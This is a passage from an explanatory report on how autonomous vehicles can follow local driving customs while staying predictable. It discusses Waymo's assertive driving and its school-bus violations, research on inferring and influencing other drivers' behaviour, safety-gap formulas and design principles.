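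The size of the gap between an autonomous vehicle's speed and that of surrounding traffic matters most. If the limit is 55 mph and traffic averages 62, a vehicle driving at the limit is well inside the flat part of West and Dunn's curve, so the evidence gives it no safety reason to speed. It will still annoy other drivers, and it should stay in the slow lane, where they expect slower vehicles. Where traffic runs 20 mph over the limit, the case for keeping up is stronger, but the better response may be to use another road or ask the road authority to change or enforce the limit.

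### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo has gone further than most companies in making its cars drive like local drivers. Chris Ludwick, a product director there, told The Wall Street Journal that the company needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy. The change began well before the newspaper reported it in 2025. Waymo wrote in 2022 that updates during the previous year had made its cars drive more confidently, which let them pass between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car.

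Passengers saw the benefit. One woman had stopped taking Waymo's cars downtown after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She now finds they handle traffic as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes startle her by passing other cars so closely. People outside the cars were less sure. A driver watched two Waymo cars change lanes simultaneously in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. In another case, a car changed lanes without signalling.

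A woman also told the newspaper that a Waymo car had made a rolling stop at a junction, slowing without quite stopping. She had heard the story from a friend, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

The illegal U-turn is better documented. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made a U-turn in front of them where a sign prohibited it. They stopped the car but had no driver to fine. Newsday (2025) reported that the police department wrote that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, but said that the cars are meant to respect the rules of the road and that those rules sometimes conflict.

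That defence works for the double-parked truck, where the car must either cross the line or block the lane, but not for the U-turn, since the car could have driven on and turned somewhere else. There is no sign that drivers in San Bruno expect U-turns at that junction, so custom can't excuse it either.

These are a handful of anecdotes from a fleet that was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's crash rates are well below those of human drivers, which is somewhat reassuring, but the totals combine older and newer software, so they can't show whether assertiveness made the cars safer or less safe. Finding out would require Waymo to publish its crashes by software version.

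### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

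According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes misclassified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. If that account is right, the cars broke the law because the software misapplied a rule for giving way, rather than because of their new assertiveness.

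Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. But by January the Austin district had counted 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Both cities' school districts asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school.

One of the January cases bears on local custom. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, an American accident investigator, uses video from 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a multi-lane road. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth driver passed, the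 assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, followed by a fifth human driver.

A custom has to be more than what most drivers do, because most drivers on that road that morning passed the bus. A car that learned from them would have learned to pass it too. The children most needed the cars to be predictable, and they had good reason to expect traffic to stop.

In November 2026 NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand. But violations continued, and the January case shows that some had a different cause. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March,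 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### When an update changes what people have learned

A change in an autonomous vehicle's driving style can surprise people even if the new style is closer to local custom. A pedestrian in San Francisco told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo car had caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Plenty of human drivers do the same, but he had learned not to expect it from Waymo's cars.

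Drivers with the most experience of autonomous vehicles may adjust most slowly when the vehicles' behavior changes. Suppose a driver has met Waymo's cars at 50 four-way stops and they yielded to her at 49, so she expects them to yield 98% of the time. An update then makes them yield half of the time. After ten more meetings, in which they yield five times, they have yielded to her in 54 of 60. If she gives every meeting equal weight, she still expects them to yield 90% of the time. A newcomer who has seen only the last ten meetings would correctly expect 50%.

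Real drivers probably give more weight to recent events, especially frightening ones, so this overstates how long the wrong expectation lasts. But the cars look the same after an update. When a road authority changes who has priority at a junction, it puts up signs to warn regular users. A company could similarly announce changes that affect who goes first, and introduce them in small steps. The case for the change still stands, because some drivers push in front of a car that always waits.

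### Cars in London and Tokyo

Moving a car to a new country tests whether it has learned driving customs in general or only those of one city, but there is little evidence so far. In Tokyo, Waymo began in 2025 by having local taxi drivers drive its cars manually to collect data. In London, the cars that Uber and the British company Wayve introduced in September still carried safety drivers (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay in driverless service on technical trouble and on disputes within the transport authority and City Hall.

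On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car on London's Old Kent Road tried to leave a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street and collided with a motorcycle coming the other way, according to an essay on robotaxis and congestion (O'Malley, 2026). British traffic drives on the left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane. London's motorcyclists also often ride past queues where a car couldn't fit, and local drivers learn to look for them before turning. It is unknown whether any of this played a part in the crash, and one collision isn't enough to judge how well the cars drive in general.

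The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers what the city should require of driverless passenger services before consenting to them, including on road danger, congestion and dealing with emergency services. Companies could help inform those requirements by reporting where safety drivers in the supervised cars took over because of a misunderstanding with another road user.

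### What the rules allow

Current rules mostly require autonomous vehicles to obey traffic law and barely address custom. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. It covers systems that can hand control back to a driver, so it doesn't settle what a robotaxi should do when a parked truck blocks its lane.

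Since July 2026, California law has let police cite the operator of a driverless car. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) described the law before it took effect. The officers in that report could now cite the operator for the U-turn. The law gives companies a reason to drop illegal driving habits that bring them little benefit, but an officer could also cite the operator of a car that crossed a double line because it had no better option.

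Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more flexible. It aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and it treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. A careful and competent driver goes round a parked truck when the road is clear and lets people merge, so the standard leaves room for custom. It also excludes much of what people do, since the average driver is often neither careful nor competent. But an engineer can't tell from the standard in advance which offences a regulator will accept.

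### Strict obedience, judgement or a list

Strict obedience to traffic law has advantages. Anyone can look up the rule, a tester can check whether the car followed it, and a company can't excuse a dangerous shortcut by saying that everyone takes it. But if a parked truck blocks the lane on a road with a double line, a strictly obedient car would wait until the truck moved, while the drivers behind it crossed the line to pass both.

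Another policy is to follow customs whenever the car judges it safe. Tesla tried this with rolling stops. Its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise, had a setting that let the car roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The setting worked only on slower streets and when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but NHTSA objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature with a software update.

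The regulator was right, because the custom saves so little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², stopping fully instead of rolling through at 9 km/h adds about 1.3 seconds. The driver behind has seen the stop sign too, so a full stop shouldn't surprise her. A fleet also repeats its choices far more often than any single driver does. If 3,000 cars each rolled through 50 stop signs a day, the fleet would do so 150,000 times a day. Even if the sensors missed a person in the way in only one of every ten million roll-throughs, the fleet would drive at someone about every two months.

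Waymo's school-bus cases support the same conclusion. The cars' judgement about when to get out of the way depended on a prediction that an update had made worse. In the January case, the car also requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer.

The remaining option is for regulators to list the exceptions. In 2018 Britain's Law Commissions, which advise the government on legal reform, asked whether autonomous vehicles should ever mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle through, exceed the speed limit, or edge forward through pedestrians who won't clear the road. An entry for the double-parked truck might let a car cross the centre line at low speed if a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car can see far enough ahead to finish passing. Testers could check each condition, and local drivers could find out what to expect.

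A list has gaps, and its entries can clash. "Keep out of the way of buses" is usually sensible, but not when the bus is a school bus with its lights flashing. Regulators would also need different lists for different places, and would have to revise them as customs change. But the list can stay short, because it needs to cover only customs that break the law. The car needs no permission to follow lawful customs, such as letting a driver merge, taking turns past an obstruction or moving off promptly at a four-way stop, but it must know the place well enough to recognise what the other driver expects.

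## How can a vehicle be built to be both socially aware and predictable?

An autonomous vehicle can be both socially aware and predictable if it adapts its margins and timing to the people around it but decides who goes first by rules those people can learn. Most research on socially aware driving only helps the vehicle predict people, and assumes that people will then find the vehicle easy to predict.

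### Inferring a driver's style

*Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2021) describes StylePredict, a program that labels nearby drivers as aggressive or conservative using only the positions of their vehicles. It first builds a graph of the positions at each moment, a network in which each vehicle is a point. It links any two vehicles that are closer than a set distance and records how far apart they are.

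The program then calculates two centrality measures, which describe a point's place in a network. The first is closeness:

closeness = (N − 1) ÷ sum of the shortest distances along the links to all other vehicles

N is the number of vehicles. In a line of four cars ten metres apart, the first car's closeness is 3 ÷ (10 + 20 + 30) = 0.05, and the second car's is 3 ÷ (10 + 10 + 20) = 0.075. A car's closeness therefore rises as it moves from the edge of the traffic towards the middle. The second measure, degree, is a running count of the slower vehicles a car has come near. If a car catches up with two more of them every second, its degree rises to 2, 4, 6 and so on.

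Next, StylePredict fits a quadratic curve to each measure:

centrality at time t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t²

The curve's slope (its first derivative) indicates how likely a driving style is, and its second derivative indicates how intense that style is. A steep rise in degree suggests speeding, and a steep change in closeness suggests overtaking or a sudden lane change. A peak or trough in closeness suggests weaving, but a single quadratic curve can turn only once, so it can't follow a car that weaves left, right and left again. If both curves are nearly flat, the driver counts as conservative. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, makes the final choice between the two labels.

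Because degree counts only slower vehicles, StylePredict measures speed relative to the surrounding traffic. A car travelling at 115 km/h among others at the same speed doesn't look aggressive in any country. But the label is a poor guide to predictability. Chandra and colleagues note that the degree curve is flat both for a car that holds a steady speed and for one that often brakes in odd places, such as at a green light. StylePredict could label both conservative, though only the first is easy to predict.

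To test StylePredict's timing, the researchers recruited 35 people who had driven in at least two of the four countries studied. The participants watched traffic videos and marked when a vehicle was driving aggressively. The table gives the average difference between the times they marked and when StylePredict's score peaked.

| Recordings from | Speeding | Overtaking | Sudden lane change | Weaving |
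|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0.25 s | 0.67 s | 0.23 s | 0.26 s |
| Singapore | 0.54 s | 0.88 s | 1.21 s | 1.28 s |
| Beijing | 0.74 s | 0.44 s | 0.39 s | 0.23 s |
| New Delhi | 0.81 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s | 0.06 s |

These are small errors for traffic this varied. But the test only shows that StylePredict can pinpoint when an aggressive manoeuvre happens, not how often it would mislabel an ordinary driver. The researchers checked the accuracy of the labels only on the American recordings, where StylePredict was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the better of two earlier methods. Speeding made up 83% of the aggressive manoeuvres there, so the result may not hold in cities where aggressive drivers mostly weave and overtake.

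The cultural comparison also contains an error. *StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that aggressive manoeuvres in India were 27% speeding, 27% overtaking, 27% sudden lane changes and 18% weaving. The 2021 version gives the same figures for Singapore and different ones for India.

StylePredict works only on straight roads, so it can't yet help at junctions or merges, where drivers most need to work out each other's intentions. The researchers used it to create aggressive and conservative traffic in a motorway simulator, then trained a driving policy there. The simulated vehicle overtook conservative drivers and stayed behind aggressive ones. With 20 vehicles on the road, one version averaged 19.7 m/s in conservative traffic and 28.8 m/s in mostly aggressive traffic. The researchers present this as adaptation, but the vehicle may simply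 have been keeping up with traffic, because they had set the conservative drivers' preferred speed at 25 m/s and the aggressive drivers' at 40 m/s.

Both versions of the paper open by claiming that studies have shown autonomous vehicles to be conservative and unable to adapt to local norms, but the evidence they cite is thin. The 2021 version cites a simulation study by Seth and Cummings (2019) as evidence of the conservatism. Both versions cite a YouTube video as evidence that this frustrates other drivers. In the video, Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, waits for an overly large gap and blocks the lane behind it. Rahmani and colleagues' recordings from American junctions are much better evidence of caution, but none of these sources measures how well autonomous vehicles follow local customs.

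### Weighing other people's interests

Instead of giving drivers one of two labels, a vehicle can estimate how much each driver cares about others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, do this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology. They write it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

The rewards include progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and the researchers learned to calculate them from recorded driving. A driver with an angle of 0° is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and weighs both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and counts only the other driver's. A negative angle makes her competitive, because the other driver's gain lowers her utility.

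Suppose a car on a slip road wants to merge ahead of a driver on the motorway. If she keeps her speed, she gets a reward of 10 and the merging car gets 2. If she eases off, she gets 8 and the merging car gets 9. (These rewards are invented.)

| Her orientation | Utility if she keeps her speed | Utility if she eases off | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (−45°) | 5.7 | −0.7 | Keeps her speed |
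| Egoistic (0°) | 10 | 8 | Keeps her speed |
| Prosocial (45°) | 8.5 | 12.0 | Eases off |
| Altruistic (90°) | 2 | 9 | Eases off |

Her choice changes at about 16°, so in this example she makes room even if she cares much more about herself than about the other driver.

An autonomous vehicle has to estimate a human driver's angle from how she drives. It calculates how she would drive at each of several angles and gives more weight to those that match what she has done so far. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan.

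Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on the US-101 freeway. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoistic players in a game reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver a fixed orientation reduced it by 18%, and updating the orientation during the merge reduced it by 25%. The typical distance between the predicted and actual positions is the square root of this error, so even the best version reduced that distance by only about 13%.

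The updated angle seems to reflect how a driver is behaving at the moment rather than a lasting personality. In one recorded merge, the driver on the freeway looked egoistic at first, became more prosocial when she dropped back to let the other car in, and looked egoistic again once she had closed the gap. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others on average, perhaps because their lane was ending.

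*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* argues that judging drivers' ethics from their movements is unfair, because someone may be driving to an emergency. It proposes recording how often a driver violates others' right of way instead. This avoids guessing at motives, but the software must determine who has right of way, and drivers are often still trying to settle that among themselves.

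The estimate may also take too long to become accurate. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the vehicle's estimate was poor until the two cars began to affect each other near the end of the lane. By then, the vehicle may already have had to show what it was going to do.

The researchers tested the vehicle's own driving only in simulation. In one scenario it waited for two egoistic drivers to pass, then turned left in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. This is sensible if the vehicle's estimate of the driver's altruism is right. If the third driver had slowed for another reason, such as to read a street sign, the vehicle might have turned across her path.

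*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) assumes that vehicles don't know how selfish or altruistic people are, and argues that relying on people to cooperate is unsafe. It trains autonomous vehicles to be altruistic and to steer traffic towards better results for everyone. This approach is more robust to wrong guesses about people, but impatient drivers could easily exploit vehicles that readily give way.

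Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig modelled how people change lanes on a highway and found that the model fitted human driving better when it included how unpredictable the surrounding cars were. An autonomous vehicle could also estimate this unpredictability and leave more room around cars whose movements it has been predicting badly, without deciding whether their drivers are selfish.

### Influencing other drivers

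Merging cars often influence the traffic they join. A driver who edges towards a lane can get someone there to slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a controller that accounts for these responses when it plans.

The controller needs a model of the human driver, which the researchers learned from people driving in a simulator. It assumes that she acts to maximise a reward made up of weighted features, such as her distance from other cars and from the edges of the road. For each movement the vehicle could make, the controller calculates her best response and how good the result would be for the vehicle:

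vehicle's choice = the action u that maximises R(u, her best response to u)

R is the vehicle's own reward. The setup is a leader–follower game, in which the vehicle moves first and the human driver responds. According to Sadigh and colleagues' summary of the work, a vehicle that expects her to brake merges ahead of her. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) contrasts this with the usual industry assumption that people are moving obstacles, and reports that cars that plan for people's responses are more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

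The controller also produced some odd movements. At a four-way stop, the vehicle reversed slightly to get the other driver to go first, because the model predicted that she would go if she had more room. On a road with several lanes, the vehicle blocked two of them to make her move to a third. Nobody programmed these tactics; they appeared because the controller searches for whatever movement leads to the best predicted response, and its reward doesn't require that movement to look normal.

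A driver waiting behind the vehicle would see it reversing towards her for no obvious reason. The model includes only two cars, so it does not account for her. The driver being let through may also not respond as predicted, because she has probably never seen a car back up to give way.

Wrong predictions matter more at speed. Suppose the vehicle merges 15 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling 5 m/s faster and then holds its speed. If she brakes at 2 m/s² after one second, she comes no closer than about four metres. If she is looking at her mirror and brakes equally hard after two seconds, she hits the vehicle. Sadigh addresses this by having the vehicle stay out of a driver's lane if the driver seems distracted.

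A vehicle can test a driver's style or attention by moving and seeing how she responds. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), for example, the vehicle inched forward at an intersection to see whether a driver would let it through. Such tests worked significantly better than only watching her. But the driver can't distinguish a test from a real attempt to cross, so if the vehicle inches forward and then stops, it appears to her to have abandoned the attempt.

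User studies suggest that the controller can change people's behavior as intended. However, a vehicle can get someone to brake without being easy to understand, and some of Scarì and colleagues' participants found the interaction-aware controller in their simulator indecisive or reckless.

### Following the group

A vehicle can sometimes copy the people around it and do the right thing without understanding why. Wang and colleagues quote an observation that human drivers "follow each other like sheep". In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) gave an autonomous vehicle a controlled version of this habit.

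Their vehicle compares its own movement with that of three groups: cars that have passed through its current position, cars in its lane, and all cars nearby. For each group it looks at features such as speed and direction, and it subtracts a penalty for being different:

total reward = ordinary driving reward − β × sum of (difference from group average ÷ variance within group)

β sets how strongly the vehicle follows others. The variance is small when the others agree, which makes the penalty large. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and the cars around it average 110. If their speeds have a standard deviation of 2 km/h, the variance is 4 and the penalty is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If the standard deviation is 10 km/h, the penalty is only 0.1. The vehicle can therefore match the others' speed where they agree on it and ignore their lane changes where they don't.

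In simulation, the vehicle swerved around a stalled car that its sensors had missed, because every car ahead had swerved at the same place. It moved over for an ambulance although it had no rule for ambulances. When the other cars were speeding, it also exceeded the limit but stayed slightly slower than they did. When the three cars ahead left the motorway, it followed them down the wrong exit.

People who watched videos of the simulations preferred the vehicle that followed others, even though it took the wrong exit. Even in a second survey that left out the stalled car, 83% would rather ride in the vehicle that followed others, and 91% would rather share the road with it. But judging from the reported statistics, each survey had only about 12 people, and none of them had to drive near the vehicle.

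A wrong exit wastes a few minutes, but following the group can also be dangerous. In the school-bus case of January 2026, a cohesion term would have pulled the Waymo car forward, and the pull would have been stronger the more consistently the human drivers passed the bus.

Agreement among cars is also weaker evidence when they share software. Three human drivers who swerve at the same spot are probably avoiding something on the road, but three robotaxis from one company may all have made the same mistake, and a fourth that copies them makes the swerve look more justified. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that following other autonomous vehicles might be useful, but the software would need to count vehicles with the same driving policy as a single observation.

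The researchers chose a value of β that makes the effect visible, but they leave open how large β should be. They warn that with enough features, the vehicle will always find something to follow. Copying seems most suitable where a mistake would do little harm, such as moving slightly to one side where everyone else does.

### Keeping adaptation within fixed limits

Fixed safety limits can stop a vehicle from copying a dangerous habit. The planner adapts freely to other drivers, but a separate check rejects any plan that breaks a limit. Schwarting and colleagues build safety constraints directly into the planning calculation, so even a very competitive orientation can't override them.

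Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, is a well-known set of limits. It specifies safe distances, forbids reckless cut-ins and requires care where the view is blocked. The minimum distance to the car ahead is

minimum gap = v·ρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here v is the autonomous vehicle's speed and ρ its response time, during which it might still be accelerating at a. It then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead has speed u and brakes no harder than c. The formula subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop from the distance the autonomous vehicle needs.

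The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. The table uses two cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Car ahead brakes at most at | Autonomous vehicle brakes at least at | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 23 m | 1.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 19 m | 1.4 s |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 14 m | 1.0 s |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 10 m | 0.7 s |

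All four rows use the same formula, but the values in the first make the vehicle conservative in most cities, while those in the last let it tailgate. A company that says its vehicles always keep a provably safe distance has therefore said little unless it also gives the values it uses in the formula.

These limits are less demanding than Shetty and colleagues' worst-case planning because they assume other drivers will meet their responsibilities. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* objects to putting responsibility first, since people often break the rules and the vehicle must still avoid hitting them. Mobileye's rules partly address this objection by also requiring a vehicle to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault if it can do so without causing another.

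A limit can also make a vehicle less predictable if the vehicle reacts too sharply when another driver breaks the limit. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and a driver cuts in 7.6 metres ahead, the median distance for cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. The required gap in the first row of the table is 23 metres, so under the rules the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until it has a safe gap again. This takes about 0.9 seconds, because the required gap shrinks as the vehicle slows, and reduces its speed by 13 km/h. The driver behind may see no reason for such hard braking.

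Easing off at 1 m/s² would take about 2.9 seconds. This is much easier to follow, but it leaves the vehicle exposed for two more seconds if the car ahead brakes hard. Gentle braking is probably the better choice when the driver who cut in has a clear road ahead, so the required response should depend on how likely that driver is to brake suddenly.

Fixed limits work best when the vehicle rarely reaches them. If the minimum gap is 23 metres, the planner could normally keep 25 to 35 metres, depending on local traffic, and start to slow gently before the gap shrinks to the minimum.

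### Lights and displays for other drivers

An external display can show a vehicle's intention or explain its movement, but drivers have little time to read it. American guidance for road signs assumes that people can read letters one inch (2.5 cm) tall from 30 feet (9 metres) away. On that basis, a driver can read ten-centimetre letters on a stationary vehicle from about 36 metres. A driver approaching at 50 km/h has 2.6 seconds to read them, or 1.3 seconds if the vehicle is coming towards her at the same speed.

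Symbols and coloured lights are quicker to see, but people have to learn what they mean. People also have to notice them in time, and some of TRL's participants noticed the roof sensors too late.

A display can also reach the wrong person. If the vehicle near the parked van showed "Go ahead" to a pedestrian, the driver in the side road and the oncoming driver might both think the message was for them. A display that describes what the vehicle is doing or has seen is safer than one that tells people what to do.

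Lights that only identify a vehicle as autonomous may do some harm. In the Dutch field test, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of a test car that looked autonomous. Such a light doesn't show what the vehicle will do next, so drivers have to rely on what they already believe about autonomous vehicles.

Displays are most promising where a vehicle's movement can't show why it is acting. A pedestrian symbol on the back of the vehicle could tell the driver behind that it is slowing for someone she can't see. Drivers already understand brake lights and respond sooner when they flash, though flashing doesn't explain why the vehicle is braking. In a slow encounter at close range, a display might also replace some of the eye contact lost when no one is in the driver's seat.

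Research on external displays has focused on pedestrians, so the value of these displays to drivers remains uncertain. A display also needs to match the vehicle's movement. If it shows that the vehicle is waiting while the vehicle creeps forward, nearby drivers have to decide which to believe, and they would probably be better off without the display.

### Recent learned policies

Newer driving policies learn social behaviour along with the rest of driving. The policy in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* (2025) predicts what nearby road users intend and estimates whether each possible action would violate someone's right of way. It learns by trial and error, using an evolutionary algorithm to avoid settling on a poor strategy too early.

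In the driving simulator CARLA, the vehicle's smallest time gaps to other vehicles were 41.8% larger, while its average speed rose by 2.5%. Its average acceleration fell by 23.5% and its turning rate by 60.5%. Larger margins without a loss of speed would be very useful, and smoother driving is probably easier to predict. But programs controlled the other cars in the simulator, so the results can't show whether a human driver would have understood the vehicle.

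Published tests of learned policies with human drivers are still rare. The best recent test of socially aware software with people is Scarì and colleagues' 2025 experiment, though their controller plans with an explicit model of human behaviour. Waymo's cars use a learned driving model among human drivers every day, and the company publishes their crash rates, but these don't measure how often the cars confuse people without a crash.

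Customs have received even less attention. Dong and colleagues found that research on driving norms and implicit communication in different cultures remains limited.

### Adapting to one driver while staying consistent for everyone

A vehicle that adapts to each driver can become harder for everyone else to predict. Suppose an autonomous vehicle yields to drivers it classifies as aggressive and goes ahead of those it classifies as conservative. Half of the drivers in town are aggressive, half are conservative, and the software is right 90% of the time. The vehicle then yields in half of its encounters, so someone watching from the next lane can predict its choice no better than chance, unless she can judge the other drivers as well as the software does. An aggressive driver who has learned that the vehicle yields to her will still be wrong one time in ten.

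Such a policy also rewards bad driving, because a conservative driver who starts pushing in will get to go first more often.

If the vehicle goes in order of arrival instead, everyone at the junction can see who arrived first and predict what the vehicle will do. It can still adapt in ways that don't change the order. If the car behind is following closely, the vehicle can brake earlier and more gently. If a driver hesitates when it is her turn, the vehicle can wait a moment longer.

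An autonomous vehicle should decide who has priority using things everyone can see, such as positions, signs and who stopped first. It can use its estimates of other drivers' style or attention, which they can't see, to choose its safety margins. Adapting to a whole city interferes less with predictability than adapting to individual drivers, because everyone there can learn the same behaviour. Safety sometimes has to override priority, so the vehicle must yield to a driver who is clearly about to run a stop sign, even if the vehicle arrived first.

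### Design principles

The first principle is to signal early through movement, because drivers rely on it more than on explicit signals. In Miller and colleagues' study of a narrow passage, drivers understood a sideways shift faster than a change of speed. Near the parked van, the autonomous vehicle could move a metre towards the centre of the road, if there is room, instead of slowing to 30 km/h. This would also improve its view of the road beyond the van. Suppose a person is standing beyond the van, a metre in from the line of its side. When the vehicle's sensor is 20 metres short of the van's front and 1.5 metres out from its side, the van hides the person unless they are at least 13 metres past it. With the sensor 2.5 metres out, that distance falls to 8 metres. The vehicle wouldn't need to slow as much, so the drivers around it would be less likely to think it was yielding or turning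 off.

Once a vehicle has visibly started a manoeuvre, it shouldn't abandon it without a good reason. In Siebinga and colleagues' merging model, switching between braking and accelerating roughly tripled the other driver's uncertainty. Software that constantly updates its estimates of other people can easily cause such switching. In the invented merge above, the motorway driver makes room if her orientation is above 16°. If the vehicle's estimate goes from 14° to 18° and back to 15°, its prediction changes twice although she has hardly changed her driving. The software could begin merging only when the estimate rises above 25° and abandon the merge only if the estimate falls below 5°. A new danger, such as a pedestrian or a driver who clearly isn't slowing down, should still override the plan at once.

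Adaptation also needs limits that don't change with other drivers' behavior. A vehicle can learn from local traffic how long to wait at a four-way stop, but it shouldn't learn to pass a school bus that is picking up children, even if other drivers do. The company should publish the assumptions behind these limits.

Companies should change a vehicle's driving style gradually, since people who meet it often have learned what to expect. Suppose a company wants to cut its vehicles' pause at a junction from four seconds to two, and that each time a regular driver meets one, her expectation moves a tenth of the way towards the latest pause. If the company makes the cut in a single update, the vehicle at first sets off two seconds earlier than she expects. If it makes four cuts of half a second, with ten meetings between them, her error never exceeds about 0.8 seconds. Her errors add up to the same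 total either way, but several small surprises are probably safer than one large one. Gradual change works for pauses and distances but not for who goes first. A vehicle that yields half of the time during a transition is less predictable than it was before or will be afterwards, so the company should announce a change in priority and set a clear date for it.

Finally, developers need to test their vehicles with human drivers, including those behind and beside the vehicle as well as the one it is negotiating with. They could stop a simulated drive just before each person has to act and ask what the vehicle will do next, much as Sluimer did. This would be a small experiment for a company whose vehicles drive millions of miles a week. The company would need about 200 independent answers for each version of the software to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% correct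 predictions.
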